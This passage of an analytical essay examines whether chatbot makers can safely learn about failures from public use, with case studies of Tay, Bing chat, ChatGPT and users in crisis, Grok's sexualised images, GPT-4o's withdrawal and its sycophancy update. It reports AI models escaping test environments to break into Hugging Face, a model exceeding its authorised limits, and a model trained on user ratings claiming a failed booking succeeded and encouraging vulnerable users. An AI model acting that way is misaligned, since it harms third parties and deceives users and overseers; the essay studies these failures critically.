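The counts are much less reliable than the categories. The researchers checked 50 of the posts that Gemini had selected and found that only 35 were about AI harm. If that share holds for all 575,000 selected posts, about 400,000 of them are about AI harm. The researchers also checked 50 posts that Gemini had rejected, and their reported figures imply that one of those was about AI harm. Gemini rejected more than 5 million posts, so at that rate it could have missed about 100,000. Both samples are too small for a precise estimate.

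Rowe and colleagues report that the monthly number of harm posts grew throughout the 18 months, but their choice of communities would exaggerate this growth. They chose the 1,000 communities with the highest shares of such posts in May and June 2026, at the end of the period. Communities with many harm posts in early 2025 but few by the end were therefore less likely to be included.

### What posts cannot show

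Even if every post were labelled correctly, the number of posts would not give a failure rate. If posts about a fault double in a month, the fault may have become twice as common, the product may have gained users, or one popular post may have reminded others to describe their own experience. Measuring a topic as a share of all posts helps account for growth in the forum, but the share also rises when people post less about other topics. Dai and colleagues checked for this and found that overall posting didn't follow the trends they report.

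Posts also miss harms that people don't know about. Someone who follows bad tax advice and is never audited sees no reason to complain. Other harms take months to show. A student who lets a chatbot do his homework from September may be happy with it until his exams in June, and may then blame the exam rather than the chatbot for a poor result.

Some people never appear in the data. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably underrepresents harms to older adults, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. People in a severe crisis may also be unable to write a post. A shortage of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, especially for groups who rarely post.

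### Finding a behaviour and judging it

A reliable trend doesn't show whether the behaviour behind it is acceptable. The rise in therapy posts could mean that more people were getting help, that more were becoming dependent, or both. Among posts about therapy but not attachment, 20% also told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive effect, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Dai and colleagues don't say what OpenAI should have done with the information.

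The grief posts are even harder to interpret, and counting more of them would not show which interpretation is right. One reader might conclude that OpenAI was wrong to withdraw a model people loved and should keep old models available. Another might conclude that it was wrong to let people become so attached and should make new models less companionable.

Researchers also have to decide beforehand what counts as harm or undesirable behaviour. Rowe and colleagues included worries about hypothetical harms only when the writer was clearly distressed, and left out general complaints about account access or company policy. They still labelled 45% of the posts "user frustration", many of which describe ordinary usability problems. OpenAI's analysis starts with 20 kinds of behaviour that the company already considers undesirable.

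It would make sense to separate finding out how people use AI from deciding how it should behave. Monitoring can show that more people are using a chatbot as a therapist, and the developer can then ask users, affected parties and clinicians what it should do in that role. Otherwise the people who choose the monitoring categories end up deciding what is acceptable.

### Testing on the public without consent

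Iterative deployment is ethically problematic because a company that relies on public use to find its product's faults is, in effect, experimenting on the public. Medical researchers normally have to explain the risks to participants, obtain their consent and let them withdraw. Someone who opens a chatbot to write a cover letter has at most accepted terms of service that few people read, and hasn't knowingly agreed to the risk of being one of the 1,000 people who get a dangerous answer. People affected by someone else's use, such as the colleague in a fake picture, haven't agreed to anything.

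Defenders can reply that testing will never find every rare failure, so any release exposes people to some unknown risk. Without monitoring, users would face the same risk with less chance of a fix. Users also benefit from the product, and society may adapt more easily to several small changes than to one large one.

This is a good defence of monitoring, but it doesn't justify releasing a system to everyone at once. The earlier arithmetic supports a gradual release. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a company that checks after 300,000 has a 95% chance of having seen it, and about three conversations will have gone wrong. If the company first checks after 100 million, about 1,000 will have gone wrong. This assumes that the company recognises the failure when it happens, and even three are too many if the failure could kill someone.

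Companies can also learn a lot from people who have agreed to take part. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat, a dataset of 1 million conversations, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who explicitly agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously. Staff can try a system before the public does, as OpenAI's staff did with its long-running model. Companies can also replay old conversations with a new model, which exposes nobody to its mistakes because its answers never reach a user. Williams and colleagues report that this would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

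None of these methods fully replaces public use. Volunteers and staff may not use a chatbot as other people would, and they can't consent on behalf of affected parties. But a company that has tried these methods first has a much better case for a wider release, particularly if it tells users that the system is still under test and gives them an easy way to report problems. The company should also provide other protections for affected parties, who usually can't be asked in advance, such as limits on what the system will do and a way to obtain redress.

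Studying what people have already written raises a smaller problem of consent. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that posting in public isn't the same as agreeing to take part in research. They paraphrase the posts they quote and plan to publish only summaries, so that readers can't search for the originals.

### Who can study the conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that outside evaluators generally can't see the most informative evidence about how leading models behave, because users' conversations are private. There is good reason to keep them private, since people tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' secrets. But this also means that often only the company that developed a model can discover embarrassing behaviour in it, and that company has the most to lose from the discovery.

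Researchers can work around this by asking users to donate their conversations. Dai and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did this. One covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and also found that emotional engagement grew over time. The other examines effects that resemble psychosis. Donated conversations show what the chatbot said, which a Reddit post may omit or misreport. But people may hold back the conversations that embarrass them most.

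WildChat is another substitute, although its conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and are with the much older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues tested whether it was still useful by having newer models answer 100,000 of its conversations. Their estimates of how often the models misbehaved differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

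Outsiders also can't see a model's full written reasoning, which OpenAI uses to detect some kinds of deception. Without it, the average error for those kinds of deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. The results are encouraging for a free dataset, but they cover only OpenAI's models and ordinary chat, so WildChat may not work as well for systems that edit files or browse the web.

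Processing millions of posts cost Rowe and colleagues only about $3,500. Getting the data can be harder, even when it is public. Their posts came from an existing crawl of Reddit, run by an organisation to which some of the team belong, and other researchers may not have anything similar.

An outside group can therefore use WildChat to predict how often a new model will misbehave, but it can't check the prediction, because only the developer knows the actual rate. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their own forecasts alongside the rates they measure after release. Outsiders could then compare their predictions with the developer's figures, but they would still have to trust those figures unless an independent auditor could repeat the measurement on the private conversations.

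## Cases in which public use exposed unacceptable behaviour

Some of the best-known chatbot failures became public because users posted what they had seen or the people harmed complained, without anyone examining a developer's private records. A few did little harm before they were discovered, while others had already hurt many people. The amount of harm depended mostly on who noticed the problem, how soon, what the company changed and who was affected in the meantime.

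### Tay and Bing chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay picked up language from the people who talked to it, and some of them deliberately got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Tay insulted people, including some who had never spoken to it. Because the posts were public, other users noticed immediately, and Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. In its apology, Microsoft said it had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this one.

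On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Over the next ten days, users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and that it had not fully expected people to use a search tool for social entertainment. On 17 February it limited each chat to five questions, and it began relaxing the limit a few days later.

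Bing chat is close to the best case for iterative deployment. Roose talked to it for about two hours, which few testers would have done with a search engine. He could see that the answers were bizarre and stop whenever he liked, and Microsoft had a crude fix within days.

### ChatGPT and people in distress

ChatGPT's failures with people in distress were harder to see. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people towards help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using the chatbot during acute crises and acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes failed. The same day, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI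 has denied liability.

ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, which had also caused trouble for Bing chat two and a half years earlier. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, then give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages. OpenAI also found that its filters sometimes let harmful answers through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

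Unlike Roose, a person in a crisis may not be able to tell that an answer is bad. OpenAI gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The chatbot might treat this as play and ask him more about it, which could strengthen the belief. He would probably enjoy the conversation, and he would have no reason to report it.

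OpenAI therefore searched conversations for signs of distress. Two months later, it published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with its measurements of an improved model. The new model was released on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The "before" figures below are for the 15 August version of GPT-5, except in the last row, where clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

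| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Desired answers in an automated test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

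The percentages of users are small, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The estimates are also uncertain, because detecting something so rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 500 of every million users are in a crisis, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the total number of flags would be almost three times the number of users in a crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

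OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors on how the model should respond. They wrote ideal answers, rated different models' answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI used their work in detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, then trained the model on these guides. It also amended the Model Spec to make clear that the model should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. Changes to the product included reminders to take breaks and automatic transfer of sensitive conversations to safer models.

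Clinicians were a sensible choice to judge the answers, since someone in a manic episode might give the highest rating to the answer that agrees with him. But two clinicians judging whether the same answer was desirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. People who have recovered from a psychotic episode or a suicidal crisis might have helped to settle some of these disagreements, because they know which responses got through to them. OpenAI mentions user research as a way to find risks, but in its account only clinicians judged the answers.

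For all of these results, OpenAI wrote the definitions, built the detector, ran the tests and chose what to publish. It also reported how far undesired answers fell in real use without giving the rates before and after. A fall of 65% could mean that undesired answers went from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

The clinicians' ratings are probably the most trustworthy measurement, and they show the smallest improvement. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, undesired answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39%, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than the August version of GPT-5. The two tests used different conversations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the automated test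 may overstate the improvement, perhaps because OpenAI trained the model towards much the same definitions that the test uses.

OpenAI released the new model less than six weeks after its August announcement, but almost three years after releasing ChatGPT. It did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for every new model until October 2025, and the delay harmed people in crisis and their families.

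### Grok's images of real people

The people harmed by Grok usually weren't the ones using it. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. In late 2025, X users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's public account to alter it. Many asked it to undress the person, and Grok posted the result publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Over the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The reporters used AI models to classify 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women, or at least 200,000 a day on average.

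The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified about 65% as sexualised, which implies just over three million in total, and found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000. A count of 101 has a margin of error of about 20%, so the total for children could be between 19,000 and 28,000 if the group classified the images correctly. Its definition of sexualised included anyone in swimwear, and some of the adults may have been invented or may have agreed, so these totals don't measure how many images were made without consent, but they do show that the abuse was on a very large scale.

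Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photograph of herself just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day, she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit pictures. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more.

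The feature was a success by the measures companies normally use to judge products. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and other things may have contributed to the surge. But a company that judged Grok by how much people used it would have concluded that it should offer more features like this one.

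Discovering the risk did not require millions of users either. In August 2025, a group of civil society organisations had warned xAI that its image generator could easily lead to large numbers of nonconsensual deepfakes. The signatories included The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company also ignored internal warnings as it embraced sexual material to attract more users.

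xAI's first reply to questions about sexualised images of children was "Legacy Media Lies". On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images but left the option open to anyone who paid. On 14 January, it announced that it would stop the Grok account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely refused requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images, as Euronews (2026) reported.

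Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested Grok's private responses by asking it to sexualise photographs while telling it that the people shown had not consented. According to a summary by dev.ua, the photographs were of the reporters themselves, so the test harmed nobody. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). At that rate, three attempts have a 99% chance of exposing the problem. xAI could have run the same test in an afternoon before releasing the feature.

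Governments responded within days, but their investigations have been slow:

- French ministers had reported X to prosecutors by 2 January, and India's IT ministry wrote to the company.
- Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports.
- Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and continued it after X announced its restrictions.
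- European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. It concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand.

Ofcom reported in its October 2026 update, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, that it had gathered its evidence but not yet decided whether X had broken the law. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how UK law covers chatbots, but the company, now called SpaceXAI, restricted the app after discussions with the regulator.

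The Commission's investigation was also unresolved when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's annual risk reports in December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for risks in their own services. None of X's three reports assessed Grok, and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it, and that platforms shouldn't be free to leave out a service they have built in.

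An EU ban on AI systems that produce intimate or sexually explicit images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) notes that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. A woman in a fake picture therefore has a formal way to object even if she has never used the system that made it. How much this helps will depend on where she lives. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper way to enforce the ban.

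### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o's most satisfied users could also be the ones it put at risk. OpenAI released the model in May 2024. It had a warm, people-pleasing style. An update in April 2025 made it so flattering that OpenAI soon reversed the change. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and abruptly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Users noticed GPT-4o's removal within hours and protested loudly. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company also said it had learned more about people's day-to-day use of the model from removing and restoring it.

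On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure probably understates demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people.

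Some ChatGPT users tried to keep GPT-4o by building their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's service for software developers, which presumably made this easier.

The protest shows that the withdrawal hurt people, but users who had become dependent on GPT-4o would protest at least as strongly as users it had helped. The clinicians' ratings are more useful here, because the clinicians preferred the October version of GPT-5 in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. That supports moving people to a newer model, though it doesn't show how many users were worse off for using GPT-4o.

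OpenAI tried to keep what users liked while removing the behaviour that worried clinicians. It says user feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth and dependence can be separated to some extent. In one of OpenAI's sample answers, the model thanks a user who prefers talking to AI, then says it wants to add to what other people give him, not replace it. But some users wanted the exclusive attachment that OpenAI was trying to discourage, and no setting could satisfy them.

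Withdrawing GPT-4o seems defensible, but OpenAI handled it badly the first time, removing the model overnight after encouraging people to use it for more than a year. The second time, it gave 15 days' notice, which is enough to move a work project but not long for someone who talks to the model every evening. A company that has reason to think people are emotionally dependent on a product should plan the withdrawal with clinicians and some of those users before announcing a date.

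### Failures that consumer feedback could not have prevented

In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI used only internally was the main cause of a serious security breach. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

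According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face suffered much of the harm, although it had no part in the tests.

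Consumer feedback could not have prevented this, because no consumers were using the main model. OpenAI's own records held the information that might have helped, so the necessary safeguards were secure test environments, monitoring, and staff with the authority to stop the tests at the first sign of a problem.

The other case ended better because the problem was found before public release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

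Waiting for complaints after release would have been a bad way to study rule-breaking by AI agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect prices from 50 suppliers, and it gets the last three by breaking into a private database. The user receives a complete list and is delighted. The suppliers affected may not find out for weeks, if ever, and have no way to rate the agent. The better an agent is at finishing tasks, the more likely its users are to approve of work it did by breaking the rules.

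### Which harms a company can learn about from use

Monitoring and gradual release can reduce the number of people a failure harms, but they don't protect the first person harmed. A company's promise to react quickly therefore doesn't justify relying on public use to discover failures that could lead to a suicide or a break-in.

A company can safely learn about a harm from use if a single case does little lasting damage, the person harmed can recognise it and complain, and the company can stop it before it spreads. A harm that doesn't meet all three conditions needs a safeguard that works before anyone complains, or even if no one does.

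| Case | Little lasting damage from one case? | Could the person harmed recognise it and complain? | Could the company stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Tay | Usually, though it spread abuse in public | Yes | Mostly, within a day |
| ChatGPT and distress | No | Often not | Not for the people already harmed |
| Grok's images | No, because copies can circulate indefinitely | Yes, but only after Grok had posted the image | It could have, but it acted slowly |
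| Dependence on GPT-4o | Unclear | Often not | Not without hurting dependent users |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No | Yes, after the break-in | No |

Developers shouldn't leave even a mild harm for users to discover if somebody has already predicted it and an easy test could confirm it. By that standard, xAI had no excuse, because it had received a specific warning, the harm was severe, and a few test requests would have confirmed it.

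ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress are a harder case. People in crisis will talk to any popular chatbot, whatever its maker intends, and testers can't reproduce months of one person's messages. OpenAI could not have learned everything it needed before release, but it could have predicted that some users would be suicidal or delusional. It could also have asked clinicians to test long conversations much earlier, and searched for signs of distress from the beginning instead of relying on people in crisis to complain. Lessons from use would then have improved safeguards that were already working.

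## When user approval rewards the wrong behaviour

Users can expose a chatbot's bad behaviour, but their approval can also help cause it. Both happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

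In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the failure, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and explained the training and testing in more detail.

When OpenAI trains a model, it scores answers on several things, including whether they are correct, whether they follow the Model Spec and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, such as fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

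Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so their exact contribution is unknown. It is also unclear how new their use in training was, because the first account describes them as a normal part of training and the second calls them an addition. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for years.

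The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it.

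OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, despite vague doubts from experts, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was giving the test results more weight than the experts' judgement. I would add that the A/B test was not an independent check.

 It measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same approval that the update had trained the model to win.

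OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

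OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up", but didn't say how much their complaints mattered compared with its own monitoring. The complaints and the ratings both came from users, but a rating is a reaction to a single answer. People who complained had probably seen ChatGPT praise several of their ideas, or seen other people's screenshots, and praise is harder to enjoy when you know that everyone gets it.

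### How ratings change which answer wins

Suppose a developer scores each answer like this:

reward = primary score + w × user rating

The primary score covers everything except user approval, including accuracy and safety, and w is the weight on user ratings. In an invented example, an honest answer has a primary score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5, while a flattering answer has a primary score of 0.6 and a user rating of 0.9.

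| w | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | Honesty |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 | Flattery |

The honest answer is 0.2 higher on the primary score and 0.4 lower on the user rating, so the flattering answer gets the higher combined score once w exceeds 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A developer could therefore give user ratings only 60% as much weight as the primary score and still train the model to flatter.

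The same arithmetic shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together favour the flattering answer. If the developer sets w to 0.4, the honest answer still scores higher. It also scores higher if the developer instead leaves ratings out and multiplies the primary score by 0.7. But if the developer sets w to 0.4 and multiplies the primary score by 0.7, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.78. Testing each change separately would miss this problem, and something like this may have happened at OpenAI.

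Ratings do the most damage where the primary score barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A flattering but dangerously wrong answer about a drug dose might have a primary score of 0.1, against 0.9 for the honest answer, so w would have to exceed 2 for the flattering answer to score higher overall. For advice about a quarrel between friends, the gap might be only 0.05, because nobody can easily check who was right, and the flattering answer would score higher at any w above 0.125.

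### Training on the approval of a few

OpenAI had some warning from earlier research. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected ratings of the latest version and used them to retrain it.

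The model's behaviour was mostly acceptable at first but became harmful within a few rounds. When a simulated user wanted to book a flight and the booking tool failed, admitting the error tended to get a bad rating. The model learned to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway, or to claim that the booking had succeeded, which got a good rating because the user couldn't see that it had failed.

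In another test, users described temptations such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when those users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An average rating can hide this. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice at 0.7 and flattery at 0.4, while the other 2% rate honest advice at 0.3 and flattery at 0.9. Honest advice for everyone averages 0.692, flattery for everyone averages 0.41, and flattery for only the 2% averages 0.704. An A/B test comparing the honest model with one that flatters only the 2% would show a tiny improvement, even though the second model was encouraging the people most likely to come to harm.

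The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often with real people. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the gullible users' vulnerability into the background information that the model received. Real users' vulnerabilities may be harder to spot, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information about its users.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

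Experiments have since tested whether people like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405 US participants. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the approving version rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

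The appeal of approval in that comparison could partly reflect dislike of the critical version, since few people enjoy a chatbot told to disapprove of them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They had found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs and chose which to continue with. One was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, giving several perspectives without taking sides. A majority chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

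Two other studies tested whether people want even more flattery than an ordinary chatbot gives them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic decisions with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot.

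| Study | Comparison | What participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving and disapproving AI | Approving |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI | Sycophantic (54.6% of choices) |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary and accuracy-first AI | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary and extra-sycophantic AI | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary and extra-sycophantic AI | Ordinary |

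People seem to like some flattery, but only up to a point, and ordinary chatbots may already supply about as much as most users want. Naveed and Fain's ordinary version agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on tests with two possible answers, where an unbiased model would average about 50%. If this pattern holds more widely, user ratings could stop a developer from making a chatbot ever more flattering, but they would also fall if the developer made it less flattering than it already is.

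The accuracy-first version shows how much harm that could do. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, this version still ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so this doesn't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version's tone may also have put people off, since the instructions changed both its tone and how readily it agreed.

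### What flattery does to people's judgement

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to the approving AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after talking to the disapproving AI, compared with 50% after talking to the approving one.

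It is hard to say whose judgement was worse in the live experiment, because the AI heard only one side and some participants may have been in the right. The two experiments with set scenarios are clearer because they used conflicts in which people on Reddit had judged one person to be at fault. Participants who imagined being that person still felt more justified after reading an approving answer.

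Ibrahim and colleagues found a milder result when they compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a further study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. The studies used different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but part of the effect in the earlier experiments may have come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves.

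Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against assuming that flattering advice makes decisions worse. Their participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as whether to give a stranger a substantial share of some money, and said which way they were leaning before getting advice. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and made them slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer.

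Of 249 researchers who tried to predict this result, 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. Making it more sycophantic reduced this benefit, although people still ended up no more extreme than those who had no chatbot.

A chatbot can add useful information to a decision about investments or probabilities. It can add much less to a quarrel when its only source is one person's description, so flattery may matter more there. The harm from flattery may also build up slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal topics with an AI every other day for three weeks or use no AI. Those who used a sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51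 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers classed this measure as exploratory, but ratings of individual answers could not have revealed it.

### How users notice flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum recognise sycophancy. They used 73 search terms to find 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users described several tests:

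- They proposed a business idea they knew was bad and checked whether ChatGPT objected.
- They gave the same request to Claude or Gemini and compared the answers.
- They asked the question again without hinting at the answer they wanted.
- They pretended to be somebody else.

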